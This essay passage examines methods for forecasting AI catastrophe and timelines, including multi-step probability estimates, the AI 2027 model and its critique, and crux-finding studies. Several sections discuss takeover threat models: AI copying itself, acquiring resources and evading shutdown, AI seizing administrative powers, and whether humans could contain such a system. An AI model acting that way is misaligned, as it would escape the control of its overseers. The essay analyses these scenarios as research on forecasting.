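Carlsmith's best general answer is that some events do require many things to happen. Being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, is as improbable as you would calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. A direct estimate can hide how many conditions an event requires, and in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* he says that giving up decomposition would not solve the problem. A forecaster can at least write out one chain of conditions for catastrophe and another for survival. If her probabilities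 for the two outcomes don't add up to 100%, she has missed a route or misjudged a condition.

### Why long lists of routes give large numbers

Forecasters also split events into alternatives, any one of which would be enough. This pushes the total up instead of down, the problem named in the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Suppose someone lists ten independent ways that AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each 7%. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%. If the true probability of each is 2%, the total should be 18%, so overestimating each by only five percentage points nearly triples the result.

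People tend to err in that direction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself, and a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. For example, people who separately estimate deaths from heart disease, cancer and other natural causes tend to give a larger total than people who estimate deaths from natural causes as a whole, although the deaths are the same.

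In the theory, each description has a degree of support, s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Splitting a hypothesis into explicit parts usually gives the parts more total support than the whole had. As an invented example, suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9, so a person puts the risk at 10%. She then reads about a takeover, an engineered plague and an accidental war, each with a support of 0.6. Their combined support is 1.8, so her estimate rises to 1.8/10.8, or 17%, though she has learned nothing about the world. Describing three ways things could go well would bring it down again.

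Kaufman's cryonics estimate shows how this can happen within a chain. He had listed so many reasons why revival might fail that his "other" categories alone came to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. Listing the reasons separately split failure into alternatives and made success look less likely. So a sceptic can lower an estimate of the probability of catastrophe by adding conditions for it or ways to avoid it, and a worried person can raise the estimate by adding ways it could happen or conditions for avoiding it.

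This is a good reason to be suspicious of any split that only one side of a dispute designed. A forecaster can also use it to test an estimate, by merging two steps or two routes, estimating the merged version afresh after a week or so, and seeing how far the total moves. Any movement comes from the wording, not from evidence about AI.

### How uncertainty about the steps became 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI. It estimated that once someone had built human-level AI, the chance of a catastrophe from AI would be about 15%. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argued almost entirely from statistics that the chance was about 1.6%.

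Bates, a health economist, adapted Carlsmith's premises to the fund's question and put them to 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen of them called themselves experts to some degree. Multiplying the average answer to each question gave a risk of 18.7%, and when respondents estimated the whole risk directly, their average was 23.2%. Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplying the answers. About half the products were below 3%, and their average was 1.6%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that the AI risk community had overestimated it almost tenfold because people can't reason intuitively about uncertain steps.

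One low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can make up for it, since answers can't exceed 100%. But this does not lower the overall probability. Suppose a catastrophe needs two things to go wrong. Each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, which we think equally likely, and the two probabilities are independent. The product then has four equally likely values: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their ordinary average is 25%, the same as we get by ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying 50% by 50%. In a hundred cases like this, we should expect about 25 catastrophes.

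This holds for any number of independent factors, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Uncertainty lowers the answer only if we summarise the four values by something other than their mean. Their median is 9%, and averaging them in log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 12.5%. Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of this kind.

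If the factors move together, the ordinary average goes up. When both are 10% or both are 90%, the product is either 1% or 81%, and the average is 41%. Bates's simulation removed any such links by mixing different people's answers, and the essay admits that the method is very sensitive to this. Readers asked for the missing comparisons, and Bates supplied them:

| How the six answers were combined | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
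|---|---|---|
| Answers picked from different people | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The choice of average changes the result about sixfold or more, while mixing the answers changes it by less than a factor of two. The survey results also match the arithmetic of the two-factor example. When Bates multiplied the ordinary averages of the answers to each question, the result was 9.7%, almost the same as the 9.6% from the simulation. The original 18.7% was higher because Bates had averaged the answers in log-odds, which gives more influence to answers close to 100%.

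Critics objected that the geometric mean is the wrong summary if the simulated values stand for worlds we might be living in. In the essay's own results, the risk was 50% or more in about 5% of the simulations. Those worlds alone contribute at least 5% × 50%, or 2.5%, to the total risk, which is more than the geometric mean of 1.6%.

The geometric mean is easier to justify if the values represent how different people read the evidence. But then each person's answers should be kept together, which gives 2.3%, and the spread reflects disagreement between people. It doesn't show that we probably live in a low-risk world. The result also depends heavily on a few low answers. When Bates removed outlying responses, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

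Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. It works well there because the average number of civilisations can be enormous even when there is a good chance that we are alone. If a coin toss decides whether the universe holds ten billion other civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but an empty sky is not surprising. A probability of catastrophe already answers a yes-or-no question, so averaging it does not mislead in the same way. If a coin toss decides whether our risk is 3% or 33%, our overall risk is 18%.

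Bates answered that the spread matters, not the choice of average, because the spread affects what people should do. Bates had no strong attachment to the geometric mean. Bates compared the situation to buying a house with an average fire risk of about 10% a year. The risk is 50% if a bad electrician wired the house and 1% otherwise, so the owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell. Bates would likewise spend more on finding out whether AI is dangerous, and especially whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over, because the self-described experts and the other respondents disagreed most about that.

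This is sound advice about the house, where the owner can look up which of the two risks applies, but the survey has no equivalent fact to look up. We can describe the same 10% risk as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1%. Finding out which risk applies would be almost worthless under the first description and extremely valuable under the third. To choose between the descriptions, we need to know what could be discovered and how far each answer would move the estimate, and we can't get that from 42 people's disagreement about the probabilities.

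## Whether explicit models only restate intuitions in numbers

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities and Bates ran 5,000 simulations, but every input was someone's judgement. The laundering objection is that these calculations make a guess look like a derived result without making it better founded. The name comes from the subtitle of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where Narayanan and Kapoor complain that speculation is "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

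Narayanan and Kapoor describe how experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure is about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic. Most published probabilities come from some sound method, so people tend to trust any risk that has a number attached. A careful forecaster must also allow for the chance that her model is wrong. She can't get the size of that chance from any model, so her final figure is a guess, whatever the model's output.

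Some people who use explicit models concede much of this. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Karnofsky grants that when uncertainty is high, intuition dominates a chain of explicit estimates as much as it dominates a holistic judgement. People have to guess many of the most important quantities, and he finds they can often reach whatever conclusion they want. He suspects the chain sometimes makes things worse, because people using it have to trust their feel for something like the value of colonising space over their feel for the decision as a whole.

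The objection is that the inputs are guesses, that the modeller chose a structure that would give the answer she expected, and that the precise result misleads readers. A model can have any one of these faults without the others. The forecast behind *AI 2027* is a good one to examine because its authors published their code, a critic analysed it in detail, and they have revised it several times. It is also a fairly easy case for defenders of models, because it predicts a milestone in AI capabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier to forecast than extinction.

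### How the AI 2027 model produces a date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supports that story with a calculation of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but 30 times as fast and far more cheaply.

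The simpler of their two methods extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and then tests AIs on the same tasks. If an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of a leading model in March 2025, and assumed the horizon would double every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks of working time, while Lifland said ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

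They also had to decide whether the doublings would speed up. Each put a probability of 40% to 45% on every doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and most of the rest on a constant pace. With their central figures, the horizon reaches each threshold on these dates:

| | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 10 | 16 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
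| Each takes 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The model then adds about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems than they have released. It also assumes that AI will speed up AI research in the meantime, which makes the dates considerably earlier. Lifland's median over many runs with randomly drawn inputs was August 2027.

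Lifland puts more weight on the second method. It starts from the date when AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, roughly what the best human experts could score in eight hours. It then adds the time needed to close seven remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. Jurkovic's central estimates for the gaps add up to 33 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and Lifland's to 43. After allowing for AI's help with research, Jurkovic's median was 2027 and Lifland's was December 2028.

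Finally, both forecasters used their judgement to adjust for everything the models left out, such as wars and regulation, and arrived at 2028 and 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this reliance on judgement.

### What the critic found

A computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the calculation and its 300 or so lines of code. The most damaging finding concerns the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

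4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. Even an AI that could do only a nanosecond of work in March 2025 would pass a trillion years by then. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

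The original model included no uncertainty about the 10% figure, although the forecast depends heavily on that figure. With Lifland's threshold and no help from AI research, changing it to 5% moves the date from April 2028 to June 2029, and changing it to 15% moves the date to July 2027. METR's 11 data points are too few to determine the right figure. The critique shows two curves that fit those points about equally well, but by 2030 one has reached infinity and the other a few months.

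titotal also found that the code never used the curve Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores. Instead, the forecasters entered their own ranges for when AI would reach a score of 1.5. The write-up listed these ranges in a table, so titotal withdrew an accusation of falsehood but still thought the presentation misleading. Lifland's reasoning for some of the other inputs is very informal. To estimate the gap for working without feedback, he wrote down several ranges, asked a chatbot to combine them, and accepted the result of 0.8 to 45 months with the comment "this seems roughly right so I'll go with that."

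Lifland and Kokotajlo replied under the critique, promised to fix several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They dropped one argument for acceleration that titotal had shown to be, if anything, an argument against it. But they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and called their model the best available. They agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but Lifland intuitively found titotal's alternative less plausible. They also defended using judgement to adjust inputs, because nobody had data on some of the most important factors.

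*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* says that much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. A model of something new can't match data that don't exist. But that doesn't justify the 10% figure, which the forecasters could have given as a range from the start, as Lifland later did. So it is largely true that this model's inputs are guesses, though that doesn't make them bad guesses.

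### What readers took from it

The criticism of false precision applies more to the scenario than to the model. Lifland's 80% range under his preferred method ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050, which is too wide to be falsely precise. But *AI 2027* has a single year in its title, and almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. Its authors chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year. Their median dates were later because a forecast like this has a long tail of late dates. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

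Some of the publicity was also inaccurate. The authors circulated a graph of rising time horizons that Alexander called AI 2027's prediction, but the graph didn't come from the model. Lifland later agreed that it didn't represent the model's typical results. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add one earlier, partly because he feared that some readers would then dismiss the whole forecast. But titotal worried that people were making life decisions based on the forecast.

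### Dates that moved out and came back

Lifland revised both methods in May 2025, before the critique appeared. His medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months under the first method and 8 under the second. In December 2025 the authors disclosed a coding error that had exaggerated AI's help with research and made the median about nine months too early. They also replaced the model.

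The new model's dates soon moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August 2026 Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. They judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

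Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast again in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From those figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers, a harder milestone than a superhuman coder, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

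This conclusion depends heavily on METR's central estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, also objects to the model's structure, because it treats the step from automated AI research to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything as one more research milestone. People who expect slower progress think that step depends on things AI research can't supply, such as data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence about that.

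Nobody can yet score a forecast centred on 2027. But if the authors' current view is right, the original model was closer to the truth than the corrected version. That would not show that the original calculation was sound, because errors in opposite directions can cancel and produce an accurate date.

### What a model adds to its guesses

A formula can be useful even when its inputs are guesses, as Dawes showed with formulas that gave every cue equal weight. But people in his studies knew whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction, and they could check the results. The case for a model of AI timelines therefore has to rest mostly on other benefits.

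One advantage of an explicit model is that other people can find out what drives its answer. By working through the code, titotal identified the 10% figure as one of the most influential inputs. A critic given only the statement that superhuman coders will arrive in 2027 could only agree or disagree. Lifland's list of revisions likewise shows that his treatment of research returns moved the median by a year, while new assumptions about computing power moved it by two months at most. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and a published model does much of that.

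Building a model can also reveal conflicts between its author's beliefs, which can go unnoticed for years if the beliefs are never put in the same calculation. When titotal extended the assumed research speed-ups back in time, they implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. Lifland also assumed a doubling time of three months for a stage when, in the accelerating case, his own model had already reduced it to 1.2 months.

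Splitting a forecast into parts averages out some random error, but less when the errors are correlated. If a forecast adds up seven equal gaps and the forecaster is typically wrong by 50% on each, the total is typically wrong by 19% when the errors are independent and by 38% when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the gaps to be related in how hard they are to close, so their simulation draws these difficulties with a positive correlation.

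Calculation cannot remove an error that all the inputs share. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues set the requirements for an automated coder in three ways, using time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. Less than three months later, they inferred a speed-up from METR's report that had a probability of less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. The three methods had fed into the same larger model, and the same few people had chosen the inputs, so the agreement between the methods was weaker evidence than it looked.

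That surprise also counts in the model's favour. It had given a definite probability to something METR could estimate three months later, and its authors publicly discussed why it was wrong. Someone with only a feeling that AI was moving fast could have heard the same news without noticing any mistake. Karnofsky makes a similar point about GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates, which he thinks helped more by making the staff clarify and debate their views than by ranking charities.

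### Biological anchors

People who think AI is extremely dangerous have made the laundering objection too. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when AI able to transform the world would become affordable. She compared the computation needed to train it with biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs while growing up and the total performed by nervous systems over evolution. After allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets, she arrived at a median of about 2050.

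Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner, criticized this method in December 2021. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the biological figures are no guide to how much an AI will need. Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky suspected that people adjust such calculations until they predict AI in about thirty years. Narayanan and Kapoor, who fear AI far less than he does, also call assumptions based on the brain's computation tenuous.

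Karnofsky replied that the report was more useful for setting rough bounds than for naming a year. This is reasonable, since someone who thinks the anchors greatly overstate what AI needs can still treat the resulting date as an upper bound. But it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's suspicion about how people settle on the central figure. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, so she, at least, did not keep predicting that AI was thirty years away.

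### Tests for laundering

A reader can first check whether the modellers fixed the structure before they knew the answer. For *AI 2027*, the date came first. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. That median moved to 2028 during the project, but the story stayed in 2027, partly because, as Alexander admitted, changing it would have been annoying. The authors have also said that they published the model partly to justify the scenario's dates. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that they rigged anything, and Lifland's first major revision moved the model's dates away from the story's.

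Outside data help if they bear on the inputs that matter. METR measured the starting horizon and past doubling times, but the forecasters still had to choose between the doubling time since 2019 (7 months) and the one since 2024 (3.5 months), and they compromised on 4.5 months. The predicted date for AI to reach 1.5 on RE-Bench can also be checked. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13. For most of the later gaps, the forecasters had little or no data. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at listing such gaps, because they keep discovering new ones after AI has closed the old ones. The model's allowance for unforeseen gaps is also a guess.

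Changing a disputed input should change the result. *The practical value of flawed models* questions the accelerating curve and sets its probability to almost zero in the code. Lifland says this change makes superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10% likely given his other choices. Changing the starting horizon affects the result less, as the Reddit user's experiment showed. Lifland and Jurkovic answer that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of acceleration, but users of the original code had to know this for themselves.

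Another useful test is to put an opponent's numbers into the model. The forecasting company FutureSearch did so in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* and got a median of 2032. Its central estimates for the seven gaps add up to 75 months, more than double Jurkovic's 33. So the structure doesn't force a 2027 forecast, which is the best evidence against the charge that it was designed to give one. Opponents with more radical objections can't express them by changing the inputs. One of titotal's alternative curves levels off before AI reaches either forecaster's threshold, and the original model had no setting for that. Yudkowsky could not have captured his objection to biological anchors by changing Cotra's numbers either, because he rejected the comparison with biology.

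Modelling also seems to have changed some forecasters' minds. Lifland says that it first shortened his own timelines and then lengthened them, and that it was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028. Neither change was large, and we have only their word for the cause. But merely putting a fixed intuition into numbers would have given them no reason to change their forecasts.

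## Deriving short-term predictions from rival long-run views

Lifland and his colleagues could check their model against METR's estimate. Someone who has only an intuition can set up the same kind of test by working out what the intuition implies about the next few years and checking whether people who reject it expect anything different.

### What an intuition rules out, and by when

"AI will escape human control" is compatible with almost anything that could happen by 2030. To make it testable, someone who believes it has to name an event that is more likely if she is right than if the rival view is, set a date, and accept that she should be less confident in her view if the event hasn't happened by then. A long-run view rarely rules anything out, but it can make some events very improbable.

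Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, collected such predictions in 2023 from 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. One question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". The median answer was 25% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. Suppose a reader gives each group a 50% chance of having the right picture of AI. If an evaluator reports these abilities, she should become about 96% confident in the concerned group's picture, because that group thought the report 25 times as likely as the sceptics did. If 2030 ends without such a report, her confidence should fall only to about 43%, because the concerned group also thought that outcome likely.

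The same people forecast whether AI would be able to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines before 2030. The concerned group said 65% and the sceptics 70%, so success would lower the reader's confidence in the concerned group's view from 50% to 48%. If both groups had said 70%, neither outcome would have changed her confidence. These sceptics expected progress in coding, so it isn't evidence against them as it would be against someone who thought it impossible.

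### How much an answer is worth

Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's view on a larger question. Rosenberg and colleagues measure how good a crux is by its value of information, which is how far the answer should move a person's estimate on average. Let U be the long-run event, here an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, and C the short-term event. The value of information is

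P(C) × K(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U given not C), P(U)),

where K measures the distance from an old probability p to a new one q:

K(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The logarithms are to base 10. If q is right, K is the expected improvement in a standard accuracy score from replacing p with q. The most valuable possible answer would reveal whether U happens, so dividing a crux's value by the value of that answer gives the share of a person's uncertainty that the crux would remove.

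Rosenberg and colleagues give one example for each side. Each is about as informative as the best question that a typical member of that group found:

| | Risk now | Chance of C | Risk if C happens | Risk if it does not | Value of information | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 0.013 | 5% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | 0.0023 | 9.5% |

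In both rows, the two possible future estimates average back to the present one. For the concerned forecaster, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% is 25%. For the sceptic, 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is 1%. The estimates must average out this way, because anyone who expects to be more worried on average after learning the answer ought to be more worried already. The organisers ensured this consistency by asking participants for their risk if the event happened and calculating the other figure from it.

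One sceptic discovered the rule during the project. This participant saw about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. They realised that the forecast was therefore too low and decided to multiply it by ten, which raised it to only 0.00001%.

The rule also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, and at most a 0.4% chance of reaching 25%. Otherwise the average of his possible future estimates would exceed 0.1%. So a sceptic who says that no likely event before 2030 would change his mind is not necessarily stubborn, since his low starting figure already implies it.

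Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they consider a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the formula scores the first rise higher only after dividing by the maximum. Before that division, K is about nine times as large for the second rise as for the first. Questions can therefore rank differently depending on whether their scores are divided by the maximum.

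### Whether an answer brings two people together

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination measures how much closer their estimates of U should be once they know the answer. If a and b are their two estimates, their disagreement is

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a),

and the value of discrimination is

D now − [c × D if C happens + (1 − c) × D if C does not happen].

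The two people may disagree about how likely C is, so c is the geometric mean of their odds. They should converge if the score is positive and move apart if it is negative.

In the report's example, Alice puts the probability of AI doom at 60% whether or not artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and she is 99% sure it will. Bob puts doom at 1%, because he sees only a 1% chance of AGI. He would raise his estimate to 60% if AGI arrived and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. Their disagreement, now 1.28, would fall to 0 with AGI and rise to 1.53 otherwise. With a compromise probability of 50% that AGI arrives, the expected disagreement is 0.77. The value of the question is the expected reduction in disagreement, about 0.5.

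This formula gives a second reason why a shared prediction cannot settle a dispute. If Alice and Bob gave C the same probability, the score could never be positive. Each person's present estimate is the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by the probabilities they give to C and not-C. If both people use the same weights, the gap between their estimates cannot shrink on average. Two people can expect to converge only if they disagree about what will happen in the short term.

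### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to look together for evidence that would change their minds. It followed the 2022 tournament, whose critics suggested that the two sides had not talked enough or had not understood each other. The organisers chose sceptics from the tournament who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their views well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

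Existential catastrophe here meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. In April and May 2023 the participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with a member of the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants 31 hours. Together with the organisers, they produced about 250 ideas for questions, of which 33 became questions for a ten-minute forecast and four for a forecast of about an hour.

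The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these changes overstate the effect of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

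Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, since in a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Modest effects are also common in such projects. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had run new experiments together, whereas the AI participants had mainly each other's arguments to consider.

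### The best question and the 5% it would settle

The question about copying, resources and shutdown was the best crux the study found. Rosenberg and colleagues scored every question for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and some version of this question came first for 49 pairs. The next best came first for seven. The middle pair in the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these figures:

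| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk after the finding | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

With their compromise probability of 22% for the finding, the formula gives a 5.35% reduction in disagreement. This narrows their gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, to the Forecasting Research Institute's headline figure of 21.48. Averaging the gaps directly gives a reduction of about one point.

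If the evaluator did report the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would end up further apart, at about 30 points. They converge on average only because the report probably won't come, and Yael would then become slightly less worried. By her own probabilities, Yael expects no change in her view on average. The calculation has her moving down because it replaces her 31.5% probability of the finding with the compromise of 22%, so the narrowing measures how far she may be overestimating that probability.

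Some pairs would settle much more of their disagreement. A sceptic called Flint gave the finding a 1% chance and a concerned participant called Riley gave it 55%, and learning the answer would settle about 23% of their disagreement. The study also covered only one crux at a time. If three separate surprises each raised a sceptic's odds tenfold, his probability would rise from 0.1% to about 50%. But the surprises would probably have common causes, so the second and third would raise his odds by less than the first.

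Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group wanted to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. The question about the researchers had no informational value for the median sceptic, and it had the worst discrimination score, with an expected 10% increase in disagreement for the middle pair. Presumably each group would take a change of mind by people whose reasoning it trusted as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, but the two groups trusted different people.

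The stated updates are also unvalidated intuitions, and some look unreliable. One question was about a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters at 37%. In forecasts that took about an hour, the median was 17%, which was lower than the estimate without the disasters. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet attention from policymakers moved several of them that spring. With only 11 people in each group, chance could have produced much of the ranking below the top few questions.

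### Drawing questions out of interviews

A better method of looking for cruxes might find stronger ones. *Conditional Trees*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewers asked each person how likely it was that AI would help reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then asked for events that would substantially change that estimate and that the person thought at least 10% likely, either outright or given an earlier event. Linking these events in order produces a tree, and each branch shows what the expert would believe after a particular sequence of events.

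The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. For instance, they turned one expert's fear that AI might take over running a country into a list of things AI systems might do somewhere by 2030, such as keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or freezing the assets of 1% of the population for more than a year. Eight skilled forecasters, including seven official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the risk of extinction.

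The institute compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. These are some of the scores, as average shares of the maximum value of information:

| Question | Source | Score |
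|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI takes over administrative powers | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superintelligence | Platform | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on the Turing test | Platform | 0.27% |

The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the interviews. People use forecasting platforms to ask about events that interest them for their own sake, and nobody had chosen those ten questions as signs of extinction risk. The scores are also averages over eight people, so one person's strong reaction can raise them a lot. And they measure how much forecasters expect to change their views, not whether the change would make them more accurate. Still, the result suggests that the AI questions that attract the most forecasters may contribute very little to a dispute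 about extinction, so anyone who wants to settle one should ask the disputants what would change their minds.

As in the adversarial collaboration, the study's superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and about whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI.

### The leading crux in late 2026

The deadline for the leading crux is still four years away. The evidence around it has changed since 2023, but METR's reports from November 2026 do not settle it. They concern a related question, how far AI is automating AI research, and a model can speed up research on its developer's computers without being able to survive outside them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe,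 but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Whether the crux comes true may also depend on how the evaluator reads it. The criteria let evaluators apply their own standards for "effective", with a panel to decide if they disagree. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that evading shutdown could be far harder than the other conditions, because a leading model runs on specialised hardware that only a team of human engineers could set up elsewhere. On a looser reading, a model might only have to resist a shutdown attempt in a realistic test. The result also depends on the evaluator's tools for measuring capabilities, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure.

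The participants in the 2023 study are anonymous, so the public reactions here come from other people with similar views. On the concerned side, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic led many people to shorten their timelines, though he thought this had "been obviously happening". On the sceptical side, Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the results of METR's later tests of more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In those tests, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI to be useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

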